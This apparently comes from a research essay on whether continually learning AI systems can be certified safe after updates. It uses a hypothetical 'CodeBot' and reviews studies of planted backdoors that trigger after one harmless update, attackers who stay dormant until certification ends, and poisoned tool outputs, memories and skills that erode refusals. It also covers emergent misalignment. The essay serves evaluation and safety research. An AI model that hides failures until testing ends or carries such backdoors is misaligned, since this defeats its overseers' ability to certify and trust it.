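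The premise applies to safeguards as well as to the systems they guard. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that when engineers validate a guard for one robot controller, the validation covers only the setup they tested. It adds that replacing a robot's gripper can invalidate behaviour in a way that rolling back the software won't fix. This is a problem for premise 5, because testing a filter on January's CodeBot shows only that it stops that version. A barrier that doesn't depend on how CodeBot behaves, such as a missing network connection, is much less exposed to this problem.

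### How much the system changes, and who could have predicted it

How soon the version in use differs from the tested one depends on the design, and future systems could change much more often than Composer did. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day (500 × 1,440). In another, half the world's adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, expects at least as many models as users if each user's model changes with use.

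The other half of the premise, that the tester cannot foresee the changes, is only partly true. In a scenario from the Oxford Martin essay, users sometimes object when CodeBot refuses a request, often because they are security professionals with a legitimate reason. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. The essay predicts this drift before it has happened. An evaluator could do the same, and check in January how quickly CodeBot's refusals weaken under repeated objections.

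The details of how a system will change are harder to predict than the general direction. An evaluator can give CodeBot six months of invented notes and test the result, but real notes depend on one another. An April decision about a database can lead to a workaround in May, which leads to an exception to a security rule in June. Inventing such a realistic history for one company takes a lot of work, and CodeBot may have thousands of customers.

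Developers also lose control over the final stage of training. At present they can finish with safety training, and customers' later use of the model cannot overwrite it in the weights. A system that learns in use continues to train on customers' work, which nobody selected with safety in mind. Removing dangerous material from the training data also becomes less effective, since the system may encounter that material on the job and retain it. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model at a pharmaceutical company that slowly becomes more capable of helping with biological weapons, without anyone intending it.

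So premise 2 holds most strongly for systems whose updates are frequent, persistent and different for each user, and much less for a system that resets every morning.

### Frozen systems also meet a changing world

One objection is that the argument would also rule out certifying frozen systems, because their test results can become outdated too. The encryption library that CodeBot recommended, for example, became unsafe while CodeBot stayed the same. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot fully anticipate how any system will behave in complex social and technical settings. A frozen model's outputs can also change. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), the serving software, the hardware and the number of requests that a server processes together can all affect an answer even when the user's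 settings are fixed. In a task with many steps, small early differences can grow into large ones. If nobody refuses to certify frozen systems for these reasons, learning may only make a familiar problem somewhat worse.

A simple calculation helps here. Leaving aside changes in what counts as harmful, the chance that a request leads to harm is

chance of harm = sum over kinds of request of (share of requests × chance of a harmful response)

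Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for an exploit and CodeBot wrongly helps with 2% of these, so this kind of harm occurs once in 50,000 requests. If CodeBot is frozen and such requests become twice as common, the rate rises to one in 25,000. An evaluator can calculate this from a log of requests and the January test, without testing CodeBot again, provided that the new requests resemble the ones in the test. But if CodeBot has also learned to help with 10% of them, the rate is one in 5,000, and the evaluator can't calculate it from the January test because the 2% is out of date.

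Another advantage of frozen systems is that every customer uses the same version. When it fails for one customer, the developer can reproduce the failure, learn something about every other copy, and correct them all. If each customer's CodeBot has learned different things, the developer may learn little about the other copies from a failure at one company.

Learning can also push a system in a particular direction. Refusals may weaken because users reward compliance, whereas new encryption flaws appear regardless of what users reward. But learning can also repair damage that the world causes, as when CodeBot reads the security notices in May. The objection is right that no test result lasts forever, but the evaluator of a learning system has to track changes in the system as well as in the world, while a frozen system requires only the latter.

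### Licensing people who never stop learning

The Oxford Martin essay compares current evaluations to a driving test, and a learning system to a car that modifies its own engine after the test. But drivers also change after their tests, and societies still license them, as they do pilots and doctors, who spend decades learning from experience that no examiner could have foreseen. If premises 1 to 4 ruled out certification, they would seem to rule out these licences too.

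Part of the answer is that examiners of pilots don't rely on one test. Under the traditional US rules for airlines, a captain has to pass a proficiency check every 12 months and, every six months, either take another check or complete simulator training. The check includes emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Captains also need regular medical examinations and an annual line check, in which an examiner watches them on an ordinary flight. Many airlines use an approved alternative programme with a different schedule. Doctors in Britain have annual appraisals and normally have to revalidate their licences every five years.

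Such intervals make sense because people change slowly. A pilot's skills may fade gradually between checks, whereas Cursor replaced Composer's weights several times a day. According to research Chan cites, brains stay stable while learning because they normally add new information to long-term knowledge gradually, and do so quickly only when it fits what the person already knows. Chan also borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience readily changes the beliefs at the edge while logic and basic values at the centre rarely change. The slides leave open whether neural networks have such a stable centre, and whether it holds the right things.

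A pilot's bad habit also endangers only that pilot's flights, while a bad update to a shared model can reach every customer within hours. But being able to copy a model helps with testing. Evaluators can run a thousand copies of CodeBot through different emergencies at once, or return it to an earlier state and try again, which a flight examiner can't do with a pilot.

Examiners also know from long experience with other pilots which abilities go together, so when a captain handles an engine failure calmly, they can reasonably expect competence in emergencies that the check left out. Pilots may fly more carefully when an examiner is watching, but examiners know this and roughly how much it matters. AI testers have far less experience of this kind to draw on, and a model that is excellent at one task can fail unexpectedly at another that people would find easier.

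Liability also works differently for an AI system. Captains share the danger with their passengers, and a pilot or doctor who does serious harm may lose a career. CodeBot has no career to lose, so the incentives have to apply to the companies and people around it. Wilf-Townsend describes how continual learning could make it unclear which of them is responsible. In one example, a developer takes effective steps to stop a model from discriminating by race, a software firm adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have no means of noticing the change, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls what the model learns.

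Pilot licensing shows that officials can usefully approve someone who keeps learning and changing. The approval is never a mathematical guarantee, and it comes with constraints, such as a second pilot in the cockpit and instructions from air traffic control. A similar approach might work for an AI system that changed slowly, in one closely watched line of versions, with a company clearly liable for it. Examiners would still have to decide which changes are too large to leave until the next regular check. Aviation has a rule for some such changes, so a pilot who moves from a Boeing 737 to an Airbus A320 needs a new type rating, with its own training and test. There is no agreed list of CodeBot updates that would require a new test.

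## What a test of one version shows about the next

To decide which CodeBot updates need a new test, an examiner has to know how much of the old result still holds after each one. If an update changes few of CodeBot's outputs, it can't change the failure rate by much. Premise 3, that no test of the earlier version bounds the behaviour of the later one, is therefore false as stated. But the bound is loose, and nobody can use it without knowing how many of the outputs changed.

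### Failure rates that carry over

The earlier calculation, in which 3,000 clean tests put CodeBot's failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, works for any number of tests *n*. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of no failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5%, and it is very close to

*p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 0.03% for 10,000 clean tests, and getting down to one in a million takes three million.

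The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests CodeBot will receive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses explanations other than reliability for a long run of successes. An error in the test generator may prevent it from producing the inputs on which the system fails. Or the tests may be so strongly correlated that thousands of them provide little more information than one. A few early failures can be evidence against this second explanation, because perfectly correlated tests would all pass or all fail. More tests without failures won't rule out either explanation, so the evaluator needs another kind of evidence, such as a check of how the test generator works.

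Now suppose CodeBot changes. The total variation distance between two versions' outputs is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outputs. The failing outputs are one such set, so for the same mix of requests

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + total variation distance

where the distance is an average over requests. Over several updates, the total distance is at most the sum of the separate distances. If CodeBot passes 10,000 tests and then goes through ten updates, each of which moves its outputs by at most 0.1%, the bound rises from 0.03% to

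0.03% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.03%

This ceiling is low enough to be useful for common failures. A company that tolerates broken code in 5% of CodeBot's answers doesn't need to test again after those ten updates. But the ceiling is too high to be useful for rare failures. In the earlier example, CodeBot gave harmful help with an exploit once in 50,000 requests, and 1.03% is about 500 times that rate. At Composer's pace of 870 updates in six months, the same 0.1% per update would add up to 87%.

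The bound is so weak in this example because only one request in 1,000 asked for an exploit. An update that made CodeBot help with every one of those requests, and changed nothing else, would move its outputs by no more than 0.1% on average. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring the distance separately for exploit requests, where it would be close to 100%, but they have to know in advance which kinds of request matter.

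The bound describes the worst case, in which all the probability that shifts between versions goes to failures. Usually, very little of it does. For example, if CodeBot starts opening its answers with a different greeting, the distance between the two versions could be close to 100% even though the code is exactly as good as before.

It is also hard to find out what the distance is. Evaluators can't estimate it by collecting long answers from both versions, because even two answers from the same version are rarely identical. With access to the probabilities that each version assigns to its outputs, they can calculate a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and use Pinsker's inequality:

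distance ≤ √(divergence ÷ 2)

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1% this way, the divergence must be at most 0.000002 for a whole answer, or four billionths per token for a 500-token answer. The other option is for something outside the system to enforce a limit on how far each update can move it.

Engineers who reuse old equipment in new settings have a similar problem. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss when a good service record can count as evidence of safety somewhere else. For the two most demanding safety levels, they quote a recommendation of a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience, with detailed documentation of even minor changes. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure would give an upper bound of three failures per million hours. If 200,000 people each used the same version of Composer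 for its full five-hour life, they would accumulate the million hours but not the two years. If an assistant learned separately for each user, no single version would ever build up such a record.

### Why testing the old version can't show how far an update will move it

The bound would be more useful if tests of the current version could show that the next update will be small. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which Yavuz Bakman, Duygu Nur Yaldiz and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that black-box tests can't show this.

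For example, a very small network might have two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and output *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x* for an input *x*. The output always equals *x* if both weights are 1, and also if *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1, so nobody could tell those two networks apart by giving them inputs and looking at the outputs.

Now suppose a developer trains both networks on one example, in which the correct output at *x* = 1 is 2. Both currently output 1. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, which depends on the size of the other weight. If the step size is 0.1 and training minimizes half the squared error, *w*₁ increases by 0.1 × *w*₂ and *w*₂ by 0.1 × *w*₁.

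| Weights before (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Output at *x* = 1 | Weights after | Output at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 10.01, 1.1 | 11.01 |

After training on the same example with the same step size, one network has moved slightly towards the target and the other has gone far past it. Every possible test beforehand would have given the same result for both.

The theorem extends this to larger networks. Bakman and colleagues call a model aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden answers, and robust if it stays aligned after one gradient step on given training data. They prove that for an aligned model there is another with exactly the same outputs that gives a forbidden answer after a single step. The training data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answer. Even an unlimited number of black-box tests therefore can't certify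 that a model is robust.

The proof expresses the network's final layer as a product of two matrices and inserts a third matrix and its inverse between them. The inserted pair cancels out in the outputs but not in the gradients, as with the 10 and the 0.1 in the small network. Rescaling the weights in that network can only increase the updated output from 1.21, but with at least two hidden units, the inserted matrix can be chosen to give the updated output any value. The number of forbidden answers a layer can produce at once grows in proportion to its width.

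The conditions are mild, the main one being that the model makes some error on the training data, because otherwise the step would change nothing. The proof covers only a network that outputs a single number and is trained by squared error in its last two layers, but the paper says the argument extends to other measures of error. The construction works for any chosen step size, so a looser definition of robustness wouldn't make the tests reliable. The current definition is arguably too strict, because it requires the model to withstand a step of any size, and a big enough step can ruin almost any network.

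This is a worst-case result. It proves that a model with good test results and a terrible response to training can exist, but it does not show how common such models are.

Access to the weights solves much of the problem. Anyone who can read the weights can distinguish (10, 0.1) from (1, 1), and can apply a planned update to a copy and test the result. Access to the update process alone is also enough, for example through a service that fine-tunes a model on data the customer supplies. But nobody can test an update before its training data exists, and a system that learns in use gets its data from what its users do next.

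The theorem also doesn't apply to a CodeBot that learns only by writing notes, because its weights never change. Realistic notes are hard to invent, but evaluators can test for any effect a note has.

### The experiment on language models

Bakman and colleagues also showed that real language models can have this weakness. They prepared versions of two openly available models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and gave both the prepared and the ordinary versions one gradient step on 32 harmless examples. They then measured safety on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, with another model judging whether each answer was safe. The results for Llama were:

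| Share of answers judged safe | Ordinary model | Prepared model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| After 32 general instructions (Alpaca dataset) | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| After different examples from Alpaca | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| After examples from Dolly, another instruction dataset | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| After mathematics problems (GSM8K dataset) | 0.975 | 0.923 |

The same thing happened with other properties. After the Alpaca update, the prepared Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.549 to 0.062 because it had started giving false answers. In a privacy test, its score for revealing facts it was supposed to have forgotten rose from 0 to 1. Its score on general factual questions barely moved in that experiment, so the update hadn't simply broken the model. Further harmless training didn't quickly undo the damage. After 200 steps on the Alpaca examples, the AdvBench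 score was still only 0.185.

On the AdvBench prompts, the prepared model's failure rate rose by about 87 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two versions on those prompts was at least that large. The same single step changed the ordinary model's failure rate by 0.2 points. An operator therefore can't assume an update is small just because it is one short round of training on harmless data.

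The result depended on the step size. The mathematics problems had little effect at the step size used in the table, but when Bakman and colleagues prepared a version for steps ten times larger, those problems triggered harmful behavior too. The model's average harmfulness score rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. With steps ten times smaller than in the table, the preparation failed. That model answered nearly half of the AdvBench prompts unsafely before any update, so an ordinary test would have detected the problem.

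Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether ordinary training ever produces such models. Their results for ordinary models are mildly reassuring. Llama hardly changed under any of the updates in the table, and Mistral's largest drop on AdvBench was from 0.852 to 0.786. But one step on 32 examples is a very small update, so these results don't show how often longer ordinary updates do harm.

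The prepared models also don't fully match the theorem, because their outputs before the update are similar but not identical to those of the ordinary models. Enough testing might therefore expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever prepares a model could include the examples from any fixed benchmark so that the model passes it. This is a good answer for public benchmarks but a weaker one for tests that evaluators write after receiving the model.

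They also report that larger models can hide more bad behaviour. To test this, they trained add-ons of different sizes for the same Llama model, which has three billion weights, and counted how many random sequences the model could conceal until an update. The number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the add-on. This fits the theorem, but because all the add-ons were attached to one model, it shows little about how a model a hundred times larger would compare with a small one.

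For now, the experiment matters most to people who continue training a model from a source they don't trust. A company that downloads a model, tests it thoroughly and then lets it learn from employees' work could trigger behavior that the supplier planted. If CodeBot's developer controls all of its training and has no wish to sabotage it, the experiment gives much less reason to worry.

### Can an algorithm decide whether the next version will be safe?

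Gumbau Mezquita's undecidability result applies even if the evaluators have CodeBot's full program and the exact rule by which it changes itself. In the preprint, the rule is a program that produces each version from the previous one, with no influence from users or outside events.

The proof relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program answers "no" to request 1. Any program can be put inside a wrapper that runs it to the end and then answers "no". The wrapper answers "no" if the program inside it finishes, and otherwise never answers. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Rice showed that the same argument works for every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have.

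Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same safety status before and after an update. This requires three assumptions:

- The update makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the update.
- The result of the update depends only on what a program computes, not on how someone wrote it.

This part of the proof correctly shows that, under these assumptions, some programs keep their status and others don't, so Rice's theorem applies and no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into the two groups.

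The theorem does not support the preprint's next conclusion, that no algorithm can determine whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The theorem covers all programs, including those whose present safety nobody knows, and the question may be hard only because the theorem includes those programs. In the preprint's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update turns it into a program that answers at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will become unsafe" is right about every program known to be safe.

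The conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers "no" to request 1, and the update makes it treat request 1 as it used to treat request 2, request 2 as it used to treat request 3, and so on. Evaluators who know that the current version is safe know only that it answers "no" to request 1. Whether the next version is safe depends on how the current one answers request 2, and by the wrapper argument no algorithm can determine this for every program. But the preprint doesn't establish that every update rule meeting its assumptions rules out a general method of prediction.

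The assumption that an update depends only on what a program computes also excludes ordinary training. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but after one gradient step they compute different functions. So the theorem doesn't cover a CodeBot that learns by gradient steps, although a different proof might.

Like the black-box theorem, this result is about the worst case. It rules out any single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind. A checker may also answer "don't know". A developer who rejects every update the checker can't prove safe avoids harm from the undecidable cases, but also rejects some safe updates. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this drawback when discussing systems that must supply a proof before they act.

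Knowing the weights and the update rule doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the algorithm has both. However, Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem doesn't apply if a system has no way to go from safe to unsafe, which may be the case if it can change itself only through a small, fixed set of permitted transformations. A CodeBot that can only delete notes might be such a system, if someone has established that no deletion makes it unsafe.

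Real computers are finite, which also weakens the result. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search could settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. The preprint replies that a self-modifying system could turn into any possible finite system, and that, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can determine whether a property holds across all of them. But if CodeBot runs on servers with a fixed amount of memory, it has only a finite number of possible versions, and a search could in principle cover them all. That search would take too long in practice, whether or not the question is decidable, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens for each version. For actual systems, the preprint's separate argument that such checks can be infeasibly slow therefore matters more than its argument about undecidability.

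Gumbau Mezquita claims that a system can pass every test at every stage and still be unsafe, but the proof depends on the tester choosing inputs by a rule fixed in advance. That makes it possible to build a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. If evaluators instead draw their tests at random once a version is complete, nobody can build the version around them, and the rule of three applies again. The system in the proof is also unsafe from its first version, so it illustrates a limit of testing in general and has little to do with change.

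### Failures that wait until the test is over

Random tests don't help if a failure appears only after testing has ended. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm such a failure can cause. Like Gumbau Mezquita's paper, it is a recent preprint by a single author, but its main proof is short and easy to check.

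Singh imagines an attacker who can interfere with what a system reads, such as the results its tools return, but who waits until evaluators have certified the system. Singh compares this to the devices that let some cars pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road.

Suppose the evaluators certify an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − *γ*, and the system then carries out *H* tasks that nobody inspects. If an unattacked system fails on a fraction *p* of tasks and an attacked one fails on a fraction *v*, the attacker can cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

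*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*)

Suppose CodeBot carries out 1,000 tasks after certification. It normally fails on 1% of them, but on 50% when an attacker tampers with its tools. The evaluators certify 95% of unattacked systems. The attacker can therefore expect to cause about 466 extra failures (1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95).

The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so running more of them makes no difference. During the assessment, the attacked system behaves just like an unattacked one, so the evaluators certify both with the same probability. After certification, each task adds *v* − *p* to the expected number of extra failures. A stricter test can lower the total only if the evaluators also certify fewer unattacked systems.

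The result depends on the attacker knowing when certification happens, keeping access to the system afterwards, and leaving no trace, while inactive, in anything the evaluators observe. It also depends on the certificate being permanent, with no later inspection. Under these assumptions, the proof is correct, and no statistical test can improve on the bound without certifying fewer clean systems.

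In one experiment, Singh gave an AI agent simulated banking tasks and took 48 runs in which the agent had earned its certificate. Each run then continued twice from the same point, once with an attacker planting instructions in what the agent's tools returned and once without. Each continuation had four tasks. There were 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attack, and none in 191 tasks without it. (One task in the second group timed out.)

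Singh also tested a defence that hides the moment of certification from the attacker, in this case a language model instructed to cause violations. Before each task, the model received a message that read "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it estimated the probability that certification had already happened at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the messages were random. This difference is uncertain because some outcomes were missing. If they all went against the finding, the difference would shrink to 0.28 and might be due to chance.

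These experiments show that an attacker can exploit the end of a test, but not that an AI system would do so on its own, because Singh gave the attackers their goal. The formula likewise describes the worst case. If nobody is attacking CodeBot and it contains no hidden failure, its failure rate stays the same after certification until something else changes.

Reading CodeBot's weights wouldn't expose an attacker who works through its tools, because the weights would be normal. If the dormant failure were inside the model, inspecting the weights might find it, but Singh treats the system as a black box and doesn't consider this. Knowing the update rule doesn't help either, since the system may not be learning. The proof doesn't require the system to change, so the bound applies equally to a frozen CodeBot and one that learns.

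It does help to cut off the attacker's access, or to keep monitoring the system after certification and be ready to withdraw the certificate. Singh proves that with a suitable monitor, which permanently stops the system when failures become too frequent, the number of failures beyond an accepted rate grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks. With an accepted rate of 1% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, Singh's formula allows at most about 133 extra failures in 1,000 tasks and 431 in 10,000. Without monitoring, the attacker in the CodeBot example could expect to cause about 466 and 4,655, respectively. The monitor needs reliable information about which tasks failed, and it can't reverse harm done before the alarm. In a live trial with 24 tasks per run, it reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run, partly because the agent completed only about half of its tasks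 before the monitor stopped it.

The prepared Llama model also contains a dormant failure, but an update triggers it rather than an attacker. If evaluators certify the model and customers then train it, the failure appears only after certification. Evaluators could trigger the failure earlier by including a trial update in their test, but only if that update were similar enough to the customers' later training. If they had used mathematics problems with the smaller step size, about 92% of the model's answers to the harmful instructions would still have been safe, and the evaluators would probably have certified it.

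## How often updates and accumulated experience weaken safety

The prepared Llama model stopped refusing harmful requests after one harmless update only because researchers had designed it to. To learn how updates affect a system that nobody has sabotaged, researchers measure how often it does something harmful, let it train or gather experience, and measure again. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the system carries out.

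### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on entirely harmless data could weaken its refusals. This is a problem for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the damage as catastrophic forgetting, with refusal as the old task and the customer's data as the new one.

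They took three small open models and taught each one to refuse, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, film reviews or programming tasks, and measured the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests. They also tried several methods that continual-learning researchers had developed to protect old skills. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task:

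total error = error on new task + constant × sum over weights of (importance × change²)

Learning without forgetting instead keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model. Dark experience replay stores some safety examples along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the model for departing from those scores as it learns. For LLaMA2-7B, the average attack success rates after fine-tuning were:

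| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Training on the mathematics problems damaged safety about ten times as much as training on the film reviews, although both datasets had 5,000 examples and the training settings were the same. The size of an update is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on safety.

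Dark experience replay prevented almost all of the damage with 250 stored examples, though the model scored 22.0% instead of 24.8% on mathematics problems. It also worked when Alssum and colleagues replaced part of the customer's data with harmful examples. When 10% of the mathematics set was harmful, the attack success rate was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% with replay. Learning without forgetting did about as well as replay at 10%, but when 20% of the data was harmful, its attack success rate was 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

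After training on the 10% replay mixture, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The figures also come from finished models, so they would not show a temporary dip during training like the ones De Lange and colleagues found.

These experiments may exaggerate the danger to a commercial model, because their models were trained to refuse on only 10,000 examples. The fine-tuning was also long: three passes through 5,000 examples, in batches of five, or 3,000 steps. The ordinary Llama model in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* took only one step and hardly changed. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that long updates can do much more harm than brief ones, which usually do little.

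### Narrow training with broad effects

Forgetting doesn't explain every loss of safety. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the flaws seems to matter more than the flaws themselves.

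That training set was deliberately bad, whereas a system that learns from use is more likely to pick up bad habits by exploiting its reward, as Composer did when it issued broken tool calls. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which models that learned to exploit their reward during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave more widely as agents. If that is common, a developer who finds a model exploiting its reward should also test it for other kinds of misbehavior.

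In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems that generate their own training tasks. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. All the models they tested became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They tested two models with seven billion weights every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

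A round of safety training afterwards helped only slightly, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. However, Absolute Zero started from base models, which have had little or no safety training. The results are therefore better evidence of how a weak tendency to refuse can wear away than of what would happen to a carefully trained assistant.

### Harmless memories

A CodeBot with fixed weights would avoid these problems, but its notes could still make it less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models whose weights never changed. The agents first carried out harmless tasks on websites and saved short lessons from them. For each new task they retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks from BrowserART, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser.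 The attack success rates for five of the models were:

| Model | Before | With lessons | With a longer prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column controls for prompt length, because long prompts can themselves weaken refusals. The researchers replaced the lessons with ordinary instructions of the same length. The rates stayed within three points of the originals, so the content of the lessons caused most of the rise.

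BrowserART has only 100 tasks, so Claude's increase could be due to chance. But in a related experiment with a fixed set of lessons, the rate went up in all 21 comparisons across seven models and three benchmarks. In a household simulation where the agents kept learning, most of the rise came early, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

Zhao and colleagues read cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most of the lessons were ordinary task instructions, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, even though each one was harmless. A memory full of completed tasks contains plenty of advice on how to proceed but very little on when to stop. CodeBot's note that the lead developer approved of its exploit code would be an example of advice to proceed.

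Part of the increase reflects capability rather than willingness. In the household simulation, 39% of Claude's switches happened because a lesson corrected formatting errors in its output that had kept it from completing the task. In those cases, Claude may have been just as willing to do the task before the lesson.

Larger models weren't clearly less affected. With the fixed lessons, attack success rates on BrowserART rose by 12, 11, 14 and 14 points for Qwen3 models of 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion weights. On another web benchmark the increases grew with model size, from 1.8 points to 5.2, while in the household simulation the largest model had the smallest increase. The largest model started with a lower attack success rate than the smallest on both web benchmarks, so it was still safer after learning.

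An agent's memories can also make it safer. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o rose much less, though the model also completed fewer harmless tasks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a memory designed to help a household robot deal with hazards. At first the robot acted too early, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full, but it learned from its successes and failures to wait for the right moment.

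### A single bad experience

Memory can change an agent's behavior much more than it did on BrowserART. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a very large open model, work through three rounds of software problems and write down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and fulfilled 0.6%. With its strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, fulfilled 20.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

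They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It stayed safe for the first 50, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour abruptly became much worse. An operator who extrapolated from the first 50 rounds would have predicted no change. They tested the agent on only ten questions at a time, in one simulated business, so this is evidence that sudden changes can happen, but not that they are common.

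A more controlled version used 40 handwritten cases in which past success pointed towards a bad action. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings for reassuring people, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Several leading models chose the bad action in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the memories. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks also succeeded substantially less often once the researchers removed a set of misleading memories. In both experiments, researchers planted the misleading history, so the results measure how readily models follow such a history, not how often real agents acquire one.

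### Unsafe skills and tools

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their own skills. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to a team server, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup on a new project, and the agent writes a script that sends the files to an outside address.

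The researchers gave agents nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones in alternating blocks. They then erased everything except the saved skills and assigned three new harmless tasks in a new session. They tried 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all running on the same model. All 21 wrote at least one unsafe skill and 19 retrieved one in the new session, but only 15 caused harm there. None of the four agents caused harm in the new session when using the skill-writing method SkillOpt. On average, agents caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks, compared with 1.5% when the researchers replaced the earlier malicious tasks with harmless ones.

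This result may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience was enough to make agents less safe, because the two studies counted different events. Zhao and colleagues asked their agents to do something harmful, whereas Mao and colleagues asked for ordinary work and checked whether the agent did something harmful anyway. Harmless experience may make CodeBot more willing to write an exploit when a user requests one without making it more likely to add one during a routine job.

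A follow-up with two of the combinations complicates this. Harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came from the first three tasks, but the 16.0% figure is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% average in the main experiment.

Mao and colleagues also tested a filter that removes unsafe steps from skills and ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one. With one agent, it reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks (41%, down from 53%). A control version that judged skills only by their usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised completion of harmless tasks to 72%. So, at least for this agent, much of the harm came from keeping bad skills in general, and judging skills by usefulness alone was enough to remove it.

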